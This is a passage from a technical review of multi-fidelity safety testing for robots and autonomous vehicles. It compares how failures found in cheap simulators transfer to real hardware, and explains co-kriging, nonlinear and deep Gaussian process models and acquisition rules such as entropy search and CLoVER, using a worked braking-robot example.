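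*HIFuzz* (2023) describes a take-off bug in the researchers' own drone system that, for several months, appeared in about one of every seven real take-offs and never in simulation. The paper argues that race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, may occur only on the real aircraft. Such bugs are also easy to miss in the field, because at a rate of one in seven it takes 20 take-offs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the bug at least once.

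### Robot arms in generated video

For robot arms, recent studies have many real trials but mostly compare averages. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a video model to evaluate six policies on the same 90 real sessions each. Success rates in the generated video correlated at 0.983 with the real ones. The model received the opening image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the test measured how well it predicted the results of given actions, not whether a policy would choose the same actions when reacting to generated images. Jeon and Ye let eight policies react to the generated video and found a similar correlation.

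A simulator's success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones across policies even if it gets every individual failure wrong. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 scenes in the video and in 90 of the same 100 scenes in reality. The ten scenes that fail in the video may all differ from the ten that fail in reality, so that every simulated failure is a false alarm and the simulator misses every real one. If the success rates of the other policies match too, the correlation is still 1. Zhang and colleagues found that world models do poorly on small changes of scene, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

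Google DeepMind's tests in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* come somewhat closer to comparing individual scenarios. The team edited images of scenes to change the background, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or introduce an unfamiliar object to pick up. They then recreated the edited scenes on a real table. For one policy, the video model ranked the four changes by difficulty with little error, and simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The simulated success rates were again lower than the real ones. If each simulated run is paired with a real one, this means false alarms outnumbered missed failures, but the number of each can't be worked out from the averages. The team also reproduced unsafe behaviour on the robot but gave no rate for it, so those examples can't be used to measure missed failures either.

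Cheap simulators appear to be weakest at modelling contact. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their video model closely reproduced a robot arm's movements but struggled to show realistic interaction with objects. Whether a grasp fails depends on that interaction.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports that one policy succeeded in 97.65 per cent of trials in one simulator and in none of 68 scenarios in another. The result can't go in the paired-outcome table because the two simulators ran different sets of tasks. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the tasks or the way the policies connected to the simulator could be responsible, since all seven learned policies scored zero on the 68 scenarios.

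### Robots designed to pass in simulation

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) built robots whose designs had passed in simulation. Four AI coding agents designed the small robots from plastic bricks, motors and 3D-printed parts. Each robot followed a fixed motor program to cross an obstacle such as a ramp, a gap or a rope. The agents revised their designs in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the researchers filmed up to three tries by each built robot on the real course. They built 135 robots, of which 26 served to calibrate the simulator, 18 were redesigns, and four had to cross every obstacle. The main result is based on 86 designs for single obstacles.

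The first version of the simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, but none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres gripped less than expected, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. An AI agent then asked for bench measurements and adjusted the simulator to match both the measurements and films of the runs. One measurement showed that a friction pin could resist a torque of 4.5 N mm, where the simulator had assumed 24.5. The revised simulator matched the outcome of 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 that the agent had set aside for checking.

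It did less well on new designs. Of the 86 that passed, 57 crossed the real course and 29 did not. The share that failed rose with difficulty, from 9 of 39 at the easiest level to 9 of 28 at the middle level and 11 of 19 at the hardest. The count is lenient, because a robot that crossed in only one of three tries still counted as a success.

The drop from 9 in 10 correct verdicts to 2 in 3 may be partly chance, since ten runs is a small sample, but selection probably contributed. The agents kept changing their designs until the simulated robot passed, so designs that benefited from a simulator error were more likely to be kept. A failure search instead keeps the scenarios that fail in simulation, so it is likely to collect false alarms caused by simulator errors, and it spends little effort on scenarios where an error hides a failure.

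Nehme and colleagues built only designs that had passed in simulation for the single obstacles, so those tests measure missed failures but not false alarms. The four robots that had to cross all ten obstacles are a partial exception, because each one tried every real obstacle, even those it had failed to cross in simulation. Together they crossed 19 of 40 both in simulation and in reality. However, two robots crossed one more obstacle in reality and two crossed one fewer, so there were at least two false alarms and at least two missed failures.

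The table lists these counts beside those from the camera-guided rover that Sohail and colleagues tested. A dash means the study didn't rerun that kind of scenario.

| Study | Failed at both | False alarms | Missed failures | Passed at both | Cheap failures that were real | Cheap passes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues: car on a track | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 63% | 7% |
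| Stocco and colleagues: corrupted images | 181 | 18 | 25 | 61 | 91% | 29% |
| Same study: adversarial patterns | 22 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 69% | 0% |
| Sohail and colleagues: rover | 58 | 3 | 28 | 31 | 95% | 47% |
| *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*: drones | 4 | 2 | – | – | 67% | – |
| Nehme and colleagues: first simulator | – | – | 15 | 0 | – | 100% |
| Same study: revised simulator | – | – | 29 | 57 | – | 34% |

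In every study that reran simulated failures, most of them recurred at the higher level. Simulated passes were much less consistent, and the share that failed when rerun ranged from none to all. These percentages aren't estimates for robots in general, because the researchers chose the scenarios for different purposes. Where failures are common at both levels, as with the corrupted images, a simulated failure is likely to recur even if the simulator predicts failures poorly. On the physical car, 206 of the 285 runs with corrupted images failed, so a simulator that picked failures at random would have been right 72 per cent of the time, which is the baseline for the 91 per cent in the table.

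### Which kinds of failure transfer

Failures of planning, geometry and timing are commonly expected to carry over from a cheap simulator, unlike failures that depend on contact, friction, perception or latency, but the evidence for this is uneven.

The evidence that planning failures recur outside simulation comes mainly from the test track. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs and hypothesized a cause for each. They attributed four to planning, because the car alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. They attributed another to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk, and the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Three of the four planning failures came from scenarios that had also failed in simulation, but the fourth came from one that had passed. Even in those three,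 the simulated car may have come too close for another reason. The geofence and failsafe faults on the drones are further evidence that software logic doesn't always transfer.

The timing of an encounter, such as when a pedestrian steps out, is part of the scenario, so a simulator can copy it. The delay between a robot's decision and its movement is a property of the robot, and a cheap simulator often leaves it out. The track tests give some evidence that encounter timing transfers, since the pedestrian's timing helped determine which scenarios failed. Claims about delays inside the robot rest mostly on argument. Stocco and colleagues suggest that mechanical delay helps explain why their physical car steered less smoothly than the simulated one, but they didn't vary the delay to check.

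None of these studies tested geometry separately. Geometry plausibly transfers, because a tester can measure distances and shapes and copy them into a simulator, but it probably doesn't when small errors matter. In the brick-robot tests, assembly errors and slight differences between the simulated and real obstacles were among the causes of failure.

The evidence is strongest for contact and friction. Bench tests on the brick robots directly measured properties that the simulator had wrong. After the simulator was corrected, two thirds of simulated passes held up in reality, compared with none before, though the designs were different. One case comes close to testing whether friction caused a failure. A robot with spoked wheels crossed a set of bumps in simulation, but in reality its wheels spun against a ridge. When an AI agent lowered the friction coefficient of hard plastic on the bumps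 from 0.39 to 0.30, the simulated robot failed in the same way. The researchers didn't check the change against other filmed runs, so a different correction might have reproduced the failure equally well.

The counts are larger for perception, but the causes are less clear. The corrupted images produced many missed failures, but the networks differed between the two levels. The rover's track was harder in reality than in simulation. Both studies show that camera-guided vehicles can fail after passing in simulation, but they don't separate the effect of the images from these other differences.

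Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that change one difference between the levels at a time, then several together, and count how many verdicts change. The braking robot shows why combinations are necessary. Its kinematic simulator has no reaction delay and brakes that are too strong, and it misses the collisions at 2.0 and 2.5 m/s. Adding the 0.3 s delay alone gives margins of 0.23 m at 2.0 m/s and −0.29 m at 2.5 m/s, while correcting the brakes alone gives 0.50 m and −0.06 m. Either correction reveals the collision at 2.5 m/s, but the one at 2.0 m/s appears only with both, so a tester who tried them one at a time would find no single cause for it.

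## Linking the levels in one statistical model

Co-kriging is the usual way to learn how a simulator's safety margins relate to the robot's. It models several levels with one Gaussian process, so a run at one level changes the predictions for the others. (Kriging is the geostatisticians' name for Gaussian process prediction.) Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000) introduced the standard version in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*. They combined slow runs of a complex program with quick runs of simpler approximations, and tried the method on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator.

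### The model

Let L(x) be the margin of scenario x at the cheap level and H(x) its margin at the target level. Co-kriging assumes that

H(x) = ρ L(x) + δ(x)

The number ρ is a scale factor. In the model, if the simulated margin changes by 1 m between scenarios, the real margin changes by ρ metres plus any change in the discrepancy, δ. The model uses independent Gaussian processes for L and δ, with kernels k_L and k_δ, so knowing L gives no information about δ.

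These assumptions determine the covariance of any two results, which measures how closely they vary together:

| | L(x′) | H(x′) |
|---|---|---|
| L(x) | k_L(x, x′) | ρ k_L(x, x′) |
| H(x) | ρ k_L(x, x′) | ρ² k_L(x, x′) + k_δ(x, x′) |

The top left block is the simulator's own kernel. The two blocks that mix L and H let a simulated run inform a real prediction. They contain only ρ and k_L because δ is independent of the simulator. If ρ is zero, these blocks are zero and simulated runs don't affect real predictions. The bottom right block has two terms because real runs share both the scaled simulator margin and the discrepancy.

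To make a prediction, the tester puts the runs from both levels into one list and applies the single-level formulas for the mean and variance. Each kernel value comes from the block that matches the levels of the two runs. The tester usually estimates ρ and the kernel settings by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed margins most probable.

The model also implies that once the tester knows the simulated margin of a scenario, simulating other scenarios reveals nothing more about the real margin of that one (Le Gratiet, 2012, *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*). This is false if the simulator gives the right margin for the wrong scenario. Suppose a robot always drives 10 per cent faster than its commanded speed v and is otherwise identical to the simulated one. Then its real margin H(v) equals the simulated margin L(1.1v), and the most useful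 simulation for a command of 2 m/s is the one at 2.2 m/s.

### Fitting the braking robot

For the braking robot, the exact link between the kinematic simulator and reality is

H = 1.5L − 0.75 − 0.3v

The scale factor is 1.5 because the simulated brakes are 1.5 times as strong as the real ones, so the real braking distance is 1.5 times as long. The term −0.3v subtracts the distance covered during the reaction delay. The constant −0.75 corrects for the initial 1.5 m gap, which multiplying L by 1.5 also stretches to 2.25 m.

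A tester doesn't know any of this, but can estimate it from a few paired runs. Assume for simplicity that the discrepancy is a straight line, a + bv. That leaves three unknowns, ρ, a and b, and three real runs are enough to find them:

| Speed v (m/s) | L (m) | H (m) | H − L (m) | H − 1.5L (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.10 | −0.29 | −0.99 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.49 | −0.64 | −1.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.69 | −0.37 | −1.06 | −1.41 |

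Because the speeds are evenly spaced, a straight-line discrepancy must change by the same amount from each speed to the next. The plain difference H − L doesn't, but H − 1.5L falls by 0.21 m each time, which gives ρ = 1.5, b = −0.3 and a = −0.75. The predicted real margin then reaches zero at 1.92 m/s, the correct limit, although the simulator has never produced a failure. At that speed, where real collisions begin, the simulated robot still stops 0.88 m short of the person.

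Margins can transfer between levels even when verdicts don't. The simulator's verdicts are all passes, so they give no information about the limit. The three real verdicts, two passes and a failure, show only that the limit lies between 1.5 and 2.2 m/s. Narrowing that interval to 0.02 m/s by repeated halving would take about five more real trials.

The limit is more reliable than the estimate of ρ. If the tester's measurement of the margin at 1.5 m/s is 5 cm too high, the estimate of ρ rises from 1.5 to 2.1, but the limit moves only to 1.95 m/s, because a lower constant largely offsets the larger ρ. Similarly, when Le Gratiet fitted the model to a simulator of turbulent gas mixing, the errors in ρ and in the constant were almost perfectly negatively correlated. After only a few target runs, ρ is therefore a poor measure of how good the simulator is.

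The example overstates the method's advantage in one respect. The real margin is a quadratic function of speed, so a tester who guessed this could fit a quadratic to the three real runs without the simulator. The simulator provides the shape of the curve, which is more useful when there are many inputs. With seven uncertain quantities, as for the cart and pole, a full quadratic has 36 coefficients to estimate, while a scaled simulator with a linear discrepancy has nine.

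### Fitting one level at a time

When the target runs are nested within the cheap ones, two ordinary Gaussian processes can replace the joint model. This recursive form, which Le Gratiet and Josselin Garnier published in a journal in 2014, has three steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the cheap runs. It gives a mean m_L(x) and a variance s_L²(x) for every scenario.
2. For each scenario run at both levels, subtract ρ times the cheap margin from the target margin. Fit a second Gaussian process to these remainders, which gives m_δ(x) and s_δ²(x).
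3. Combine the two: m_H(x) = ρ m_L(x) + m_δ(x), and s_H²(x) = ρ² s_L²(x) + s_δ²(x).

The last column of the braking table contains the remainders for step 2. Le Gratiet proved that, with the same parameter values, the recursive form gives the same predictions as the original model. Cutajar, Pullin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Gaussian Processes for Multi-fidelity Modeling* that the proof applies to results without noise. Noise in the real trials is not a problem, because the second Gaussian process can account for it. But if the simulator is noisy, a real run also provides some information about the simulated margin, which the recursive form does not use.

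The saving in computation is modest when nearly all the runs are low-fidelity simulations. With 500 of these and 20 real trials, the main calculation needs about 11 per cent less computation. The more useful gains are that the tester can estimate each level's parameters separately and see how much of the uncertainty comes from each level.

Le Gratiet's turbulence simulator took 15 seconds per run with a coarse mesh and 8 minutes with a fine one. The study used 25 coarse runs, which together took less time than a single fine run, and 5 fine runs. A Gaussian process fitted to the five fine runs alone had a typical error of 0.133 on 175 further fine runs, while co-kriging, which also used the coarse runs, had a typical error of 0.038. Co-kriging's advantage shrank as Le Gratiet added fine runs, and it disappeared once all 25 scenarios had a fine run.

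The same study shows that testing such a model by leaving out one run at a time can understate its error. When Le Gratiet left out each fine run in turn and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was 0.0048, about eight times smaller than the true one, because the coarse run of the same scenario was still in the data. Leaving out both runs gave 0.10, which is too pessimistic. For a safety test, the pessimistic check is the better choice, at least if the model will have to predict scenarios that nobody has simulated.

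### The uncertainty that simulation can't remove

The variance in step 3 has two terms, s_L² and s_δ². Adding low-fidelity simulations shrinks s_L² towards zero but does not change s_δ².

Suppose that, before any runs, the standard deviation is 1 m for the simulated margin and 0.5 m for the discrepancy, and that ρ is 1.5. The variance of the real margin is then 1.5² × 1² + 0.5² = 2.5 m², so its standard deviation is 1.58 m. Even unlimited simulation can reduce this only to 0.5 m, the standard deviation of the discrepancy. A scenario with a predicted real margin of 0.5 m would then still have a 16 per cent chance of failing under the model. Only target runs of that scenario or similar ones can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

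A high correlation between the levels reduces uncertainty less than one might expect. If r is the correlation between the simulated and real margins, unlimited simulator runs leave a fraction √(1 − r²) of the original standard deviation, which is 31 per cent when r is 0.95 and 14 per cent when r is 0.99.

The split between the two terms also shows where the next run would be most useful. If most of the variance comes from ρ² s_L², more simulation will help, and if it comes from s_δ², the tester needs target runs. *Kriging-based sequential design strategies using fast cross-validation techniques* (2012) uses this split and the run times to choose a level. With three levels, the equation applies twice, once between the kinematic and the physics simulator and once between the physics simulator and the robot. Runs in the physics simulator can remove the first discrepancy, but the second remains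 until somebody runs the robot.

The size of this floor is an estimate, and usually a rough one. Le Gratiet's example used five fine runs to estimate ρ, the constant and the variance of the discrepancy, which left three degrees of freedom for the variance. Even if the rest of the model is right, a 95 per cent interval for the discrepancy's standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. Le Gratiet derived formulas that include the uncertainty in ρ and the other coefficients, and they raised the average predicted standard deviation from 0.046 to 0.058. A tester with only a few target runs should use such formulas instead of treating the fitted values as exact.

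### When the assumptions fail

The basic model uses one value of ρ for all scenarios. Shahrooei and colleagues make this assumption in their failure searches, because it makes the levels easy to combine. The braking robot shows how it can go wrong. On the wet floor, where the robot brakes half as hard, the link becomes

H = 3L − 3 − 0.3v

The scale factor has doubled. A tester who applies the dry-floor link will expect the robot to stop in time at any speed below 1.92 m/s, but on the wet floor it hits the person at any speed above 1.46 m/s.

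If the scenario includes friction, the model has some protection. No target run has tested a wet floor, so the discrepancy there should be very uncertain, and the predicted margin gets wide error bars. Le Gratiet's version of the model lets ρ vary with the scenario, as a weighted sum of functions the tester chooses in advance. Letting ρ vary was worth doing for one of the turbulence simulator's two outputs. But a ρ that depends on friction has more coefficients, and estimating them requires some wet-floor runs on the robot.

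The usual kernels also assume that the discrepancy is equally smooth everywhere. If a simulator is accurate over most of the range but badly wrong in one small region, this assumption fails, and the model can miss the failures in that region.

Finally, the model assumes that the margin changes continuously. The margin can jump if a small change in lighting makes the camera miss a person, so that the robot doesn't brake. A tester can handle the milder problem of kinks by again fitting a separate model to each condition, as Ghosh and colleagues do. Each condition can then have its own ρ and discrepancy, which makes sense if, say, the simulator predicts the cart's position better than the pole's angle.

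### Simpler links and links without a ranking

The simplest alternative fixes ρ at 1. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, who tuned a controller with simulations and physical trials, model the real result as the simulated result plus an error. Their kernel is

k = k_sim(x, x′) + d d′ k_err(x, x′)

where d is 1 for a physical run and 0 for a simulated one, and d′ is the same for the other run. The error term therefore applies only when both runs are physical. By choosing how large k_err is compared with k_sim, the tester can build in an opinion of how far to trust the simulator. Marco and colleagues also give each level its own noise, typically none in simulation.

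This additive model has one parameter fewer, which helps when there are very few real runs. With only the braking runs at 0.8 and 2.2 m/s, an additive model with a straight-line error puts the limit at 1.90 m/s, and a scaled model with a constant discrepancy puts it at 1.94 m/s. Both are close to 1.92, so there is little reason to prefer either with so little data. The additive model suits a simulator whose margins are about the right size, but it fits badly if the simulator exaggerates them. If the real margin is always half the simulated one, the error is −0.5L, which depends entirely on L, although the model assumes that the error is independent of L.

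Co-kriging also needs to know which level is the more trustworthy. A multi-task kernel doesn't. It multiplies a similarity between scenarios by a similarity between levels:

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k_x(x, x′) × B(t, t′)

Here t and t′ are the levels of the two runs, and B is a table of numbers learned from the data. *Overview of Gaussian process based multi-fidelity techniques with variable relationship between fidelities* (Brevault, Balesdent and Hebbal, 2020) describes a more general form that adds up several such products. Each level is then a weighted sum of the same hidden functions. Co-kriging is the special case in which the low-fidelity level is one hidden function and the target level is ρ times that function plus a second one.

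A multi-task kernel makes sense when nobody can rank the two simulators, for example because one models tyres better and the other models sensors better. When one level is the clear target, Brevault and colleagues consider it a limitation that the kernel treats all levels equally, because the purpose is to improve predictions only at that level.

### Nonlinear links

A straight-line link fails when the same change in the simulated margin means different things at different points. Suppose a robot has an emergency stop that the simulator leaves out. The real margin may follow the simulated one in ordinary encounters and then level off in close ones, where the emergency stop takes over. Perdikaris, Raissi and colleagues (2017), in *Nonlinear information fusion algorithms for data-efficient multi-fidelity modelling*, replace the scale factor with a function that the model learns:

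H(x) = g(x, L(x))

The function g is a Gaussian process whose inputs are the scenario and its simulated margin. Its kernel is

k_ρ(x, x′) × k_f(L(x), L(x′)) + k_δ(x, x′)

The product is large only if both the two scenarios and their simulated margins are similar. The last term is the discrepancy, as before. The method needs nested data, and the tester fits the levels one at a time, as in the recursive form. The predictions no longer follow a normal distribution, so the computer has to approximate them.

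The tutorial for Emukit, an open-source Python toolkit, has an example in which the target result depends on the square of the low-fidelity result, so low-fidelity results of 1 and −1 have the same effect on it. No single scale factor can express that, so the linear model fits poorly, while the nonlinear model follows the target closely. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation of Wind Farm Wake Steering* uses the nonlinear model to combine simple formulas for turbine wakes with detailed airflow simulations.

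Brevault and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear links on a one-dimensional function with several low-fidelity versions. When the link was nearly straight and there were five target runs, the typical error was 0.72 without the low-fidelity data, 0.11 with co-kriging and 0.20 with the nonlinear model. When the link was curved, co-kriging reduced the error by 32 per cent and the nonlinear model by 74 per cent. The two levels still looked strongly correlated in the curved case, so a high overall correlation does not show that a linear link is adequate. Plotting the target margins of the paired runs against their low-fidelity margins is a better check.

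The nonlinear model can make wrong predictions with high confidence, which matters a great deal in safety testing. Cutajar and colleagues show this happening at one end of the range, where there are low-fidelity runs but no target runs, so the prediction should be uncertain. They attribute the problem to overfitting, since the model fits the levels separately and never revises the low-fidelity one.

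Their own solution is a deep Gaussian process, which stacks one Gaussian process per level and trains them all together. They compared it with co-kriging and the nonlinear model on five standard test functions. The nonlinear model had a larger typical error than co-kriging on all five, although it was more accurate on one of them by a second measure. The deep model had the smallest error on three functions, and co-kriging had the smallest on the other two.

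The error bars differed much more than the predictions. On a function with four inputs, 30 cheap runs and 5 target runs, co-kriging and the deep model both explained 98.5 per cent of the variation. But on a score that penalizes confident mistakes, Cutajar and colleagues measured 465 for co-kriging and 1.4 for the deep model. A score of 465 corresponds to errors of roughly 30 predicted standard deviations. Testers therefore can't assume that a model with accurate predictions has accurate error bars, and a failure search could rule out dangerous scenarios if its model is far too confident in margins that are slightly wrong. Co-kriging isn't always this overconfident. It had the best score of the three on another function, with eight inputs and five target runs.

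Deep models are harder to train. Brevault and colleagues say they have hundreds or even thousands of parameters, compared with a few dozen for the other models. Cutajar and colleagues used 20,000 training steps, and a search that refits the model after every run has to repeat much of that training. Many acquisition rules also have no exact formula for a deep model, so they need approximations.

### When there are only passes and failures

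Some tests don't produce a margin. A person may judge whether a robot handled an object acceptably, or a log may record only that the software crashed. A Gaussian process classifier handles such results by assuming a hidden function f(x) and setting

P(pass) = Φ(f(x))

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At f = 0 the chance of passing is 50 per cent. The model never observes f, but it can infer it from the verdicts and link the levels through it.

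*Multi-Fidelity Black-Box Optimization for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Maneuvers* (Ryou, Tal and Karaman, 2020) uses a classifier with the deep kernel of Cutajar and colleagues to learn which fast drone flights are feasible. At the lowest-fidelity level, a flight fails if it requires an impossible motor speed. In the detailed simulator and in real flight, it fails if the drone strays more than 20 cm from its path or turns too far from its planned heading. A pass or a failure means much the same at every level, so these results are easier to link than motor speeds and distances, which are hard to relate through one scale factor.

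A classifier discards the information in the margins. Ryou and colleagues could have recorded how close each flight came to the 20 cm limit, but their classifier wouldn't have used it. A classifier would be a bad choice for the braking robot because every simulated run is a pass. Nothing in the simulated data would make the hidden function slope downwards with speed, so the model would lose the simulator's correct ranking of the speeds. It is better to use margins wherever both levels can measure the same quantity, and to use classification only where they can't.

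### How the models compare in a search

A model that predicts well on average may still guide a search badly. Tönnis, Kaven and Cramer (2025), in *Comparison of Multi-Fidelity Modelling Methods for Bayesian Optimization*, therefore ran complete searches for the best value of four artificial functions, 100 times for each model. Each search began with ten runs per input at each lower-fidelity level and one per input at the target level, followed by up to 100 more at the target level. The baseline was a Gaussian process with no lower-fidelity data.

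Two of the models are not in the list above. One fits a polynomial or a neural network to the cheap runs and uses it as the starting guess, or prior mean, of an ordinary Gaussian process. This is easy to set up, but it treats the fitted curve as certain. The other, which Tönnis and colleagues call a multi-fidelity Gaussian process, resembles the multi-task kernel but describes fidelity as a position on a continuous scale. The table shows how many target runs each model saved on average compared with the baseline, and how many of the 100 searches failed:

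| Model | Forrester | Rosenbrock | Rastrigin | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial prior mean | 1.5 saved | 3.2 saved | about equal | 32 failed |
| Neural network prior mean | 0.3 lost, 2 failed | 2.9 lost | 11.2 lost, 9 failed | 5.1 lost, 34 failed |
| Multi-fidelity Gaussian process | 2.4 lost, 23 failed | 4.6 saved | 2.8 saved | 7.8 saved, 1 failed |
| Multi-task | 6.5 saved | 13.8 saved, 5 failed | 2.1 lost, some failed | 3.0 saved, 8 failed |
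| Recursive co-kriging | 5.8 saved | 10.1 saved | 0.3 saved | 8.6 saved |

Only recursive co-kriging beat the baseline on average on all four functions. The multi-task model saved more on the first two, but it sometimes failed to fit, probably because it has more parameters to estimate. All 23 failures of the multi-fidelity Gaussian process on the Forrester function were also fitting errors. An automated search should therefore have a fallback for fitting errors, such as a model of the target runs alone.

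The results support co-kriging as the first model to try, but they don't show how much it would reduce testing on a robot. The test functions are artificial, with at most a few low-fidelity levels of known form. The comparison left out the nonlinear and deep models and ignored the resources used by low-fidelity runs. The searches were also for a single best value, not for every region of failure.

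The Rastrigin function is the closest to a tester's worst case. Its low-fidelity versions give poor values around the true optimum, so they steer the search towards places that only look good. With recursive co-kriging, 70 per cent of the searches still finished sooner than the baseline, by 4.7 runs on average, but the rest did no better or were slower. A simulator misleads a failure search in the same way if it shows comfortable margins where the real robot fails. Every later run here was at the target level, which gave the search far more chances to correct the mistake than a tester has who can run only a handful of real trials.

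## Choosing the next scenario and the level to run it at

A joint model predicts the real margin of every scenario, but the tester still has to decide what to run next. Picking the lowest value of m(x) − √β·s(x) chooses a scenario but not the level to run it at. With several levels, a rule also has to weigh a quick simulator run against a slow trial on the robot. The better choice depends on whether the tester wants to find the worst failure, the boundary between safe and unsafe speeds, or the failure rate. For the braking robot, the worst failure is the collision at 2.5 m/s, and the boundary is at 1.92 m/s. The failure rate is how often the robot meets a person while driving faster than 1.92 m/s, so it also depends on how people use the robot. A run that helps to find one of these may give no information about the others.

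### The single worst failure

Entropy search looks for the scenario with the lowest target margin. For each scenario x, the surrogate gives a probability p(x) that x is the worst one. The entropy of these probabilities measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is:

S = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If eight scenarios are equally likely to be the worst, S is 3 bits. A run that narrows them to four lowers S to 2 bits, so it is worth 1 bit. Nobody knows the result of a run in advance, so the rule averages over the results that the surrogate considers possible. It then divides by cᵢ, the price of a run at level i, and picks the scenario and level with the highest value of

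(S − E[S after running x at level i]) / cᵢ

Marco and colleagues extended entropy search to use both a simulator and a physical machine. They point out that without the division, the rule would always choose the physical machine, because only a physical run measures the real result directly.

Suppose a simulator run takes 1 minute and should yield 0.02 bits of information, while a hardware run takes 50 minutes and should yield 0.6 bits. The hardware run yields 0.012 bits per minute, so the simulator is the better choice, even though each of its runs yields only a thirtieth as much information. Later simulator runs yield less because they can't reduce the uncertainty about the discrepancy between simulator and hardware. Once they yield only 0.005 bits, the hardware run is the better choice. Its result may reveal new uncertainty that simulator runs can reduce, so the search can switch back.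 In one search by Marco and colleagues, where a simulation took 1 second and a physical run 30, the rule chose the physical machine for the tenth and fourteenth runs and the simulator for the others.

The rule looks only one run ahead and ignores the remaining budget. With 55 units left, six more simulator runs would leave too few for a hardware run, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for hardware at the start. A more serious problem is that the rule relies on the surrogate to predict how many bits a run will yield. If the surrogate underestimates the discrepancy, it might predict 0.05 bits from the same hardware run instead of 0.6. That is 0.001 bits per unit, so the rule would keep choosing the simulator even when a simulator run was predicted to yield only 0.005 bits, and the hardware run that could expose the mistake might never happen. Errors in the number of units assigned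 to each run do less harm. Marco and colleagues note that assigning too many units to the simulator leads to unnecessary physical runs but doesn't stop the search from finding the right answer.

Shahrooei and colleagues use the same rule to look for failures, and report that it reduces the number of target runs. A tester who uses it should still run the final scenario at the target level, because the surrogate's uncertainty about which scenario is worst can fall almost to zero before anyone has run that scenario there.

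For the braking robot, after a few runs the surrogate would give a probability close to 1 that the top speed is the worst. Entropy search would then assign almost no value to further runs, even if the tester still couldn't say whether 1.8 m/s is safe.

Upper-confidence rules work with bounds instead of entropy. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, assume that the tester knows a cap ζᵢ on how far level i can differ from the target in any scenario. Their method looks for the highest value of a function, so for safety margins the signs have to be reversed. Each level then gives a lower bound on the target margin:

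bᵢ(x) = mᵢ(x) − √β·sᵢ(x) − ζᵢ

Here mᵢ and sᵢ come from a separate Gaussian process for each level. For each scenario, the rule keeps the highest of these bounds, since that is the tightest, and it picks the scenario where this bound is lowest. It then runs that scenario at the lowest level where the uncertainty √β·sᵢ(x) is still above a threshold. It skips levels with less uncertainty because even knowing the margin there exactly would leave the target margin uncertain by ζᵢ.

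The simulator's error for the braking robot is largest at the top speed, where it reaches 1.27 m. A simulated margin of 1.33 m at 1 m/s therefore guarantees a real margin of at least 0.06 m, so that speed needs no trial on the robot. At 1.5 m/s the lower bound on the real margin is −0.15 m, so simulation alone can't rule out a collision. But a tester rarely knows a simulator's largest error. Someone who guessed 0.4 m would get a positive bound at every speed and might declare the robot safe. Following the rule would still lead to a real trial at 2.5 m/s, where the bound is lowest, and that trial would reveal the collision.

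Kandasamy and colleagues prove that, if the caps are right, nearly all target runs go to scenarios that lower-fidelity results can't rule out. They also warn that a search can get stuck at the best point of a lower-fidelity level if it explores too little at the target level. In a failure search, that would mean running the robot only near the worst simulated scenario and missing a scenario elsewhere that is worse in reality.

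A third family, knowledge-gradient rules, values a run by how far it is expected to lower the lowest predicted margin, so the value is measured in metres rather than bits. If two scenarios are almost equally bad, entropy search can assign up to 1 bit to finding out which is worse by a millimetre, while a knowledge-gradient rule assigns that almost no value. The knowledge-gradient valuation seems closer to what a safety tester cares about.

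### The boundary between safe and unsafe

To set a speed limit or map every region where the robot fails, a tester needs to know where the margin crosses zero. Contour-finding rules place runs where the surrogate's estimate of this boundary is uncertain.

*Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources* (Marques, Lam and Willcox, 2018) introduced a rule called CLoVER. For each scenario, it sorts the possible target margins into three groups: clearly below zero, close to zero (within two of the surrogate's standard deviations) and clearly above zero. The entropy of the three groups' probabilities measures the uncertainty about that scenario, and the average over all scenarios is the contour entropy. CLoVER picks the scenario and level expected to reduce this average most relative to the price of the run.

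A scenario with a predicted margin of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m is almost certainly above the band around zero, so its entropy is only 0.015 bits. With the same standard deviation and a predicted margin of 0.4 m, a scenario is equally likely to be inside the band or above it, so its entropy is 1 bit. Oddly, a scenario with a predicted margin of exactly zero has an entropy of 0.31 bits however large its standard deviation, because the band widens along with the uncertainty. Marques and colleagues chose the band's width by experiment. A band of one standard deviation worked about as well, and three worked considerably worse.

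One test of CLoVER used an artificial function with two inputs and two lower-fidelity versions, whose runs counted as a hundredth and a thousandth of a target run. Over 100 searches, the median total was equivalent to 18.1 target runs, compared with 38.0 using the target alone. The random runs at the start made up 10 of the 18.1, so the runs chosen by the rule added only about eight.

Their second test was to find the point at which a simulated chemical reactor becomes unstable. A run of the detailed model took 500 to 3,000 times as much computing as a run of the simplified one. After two random starting points, CLoVER ran the simplified model 11 times across the range and then the detailed model twice near the boundary. It ran the simplified model eight more times to check for other boundaries. The search found the right value with four runs of the detailed model in total. However, Marques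 and colleagues replaced the usual starting guess for how quickly the function varies, because it suited only very smooth functions. A tester with a new robot may not know that the usual guess is wrong.

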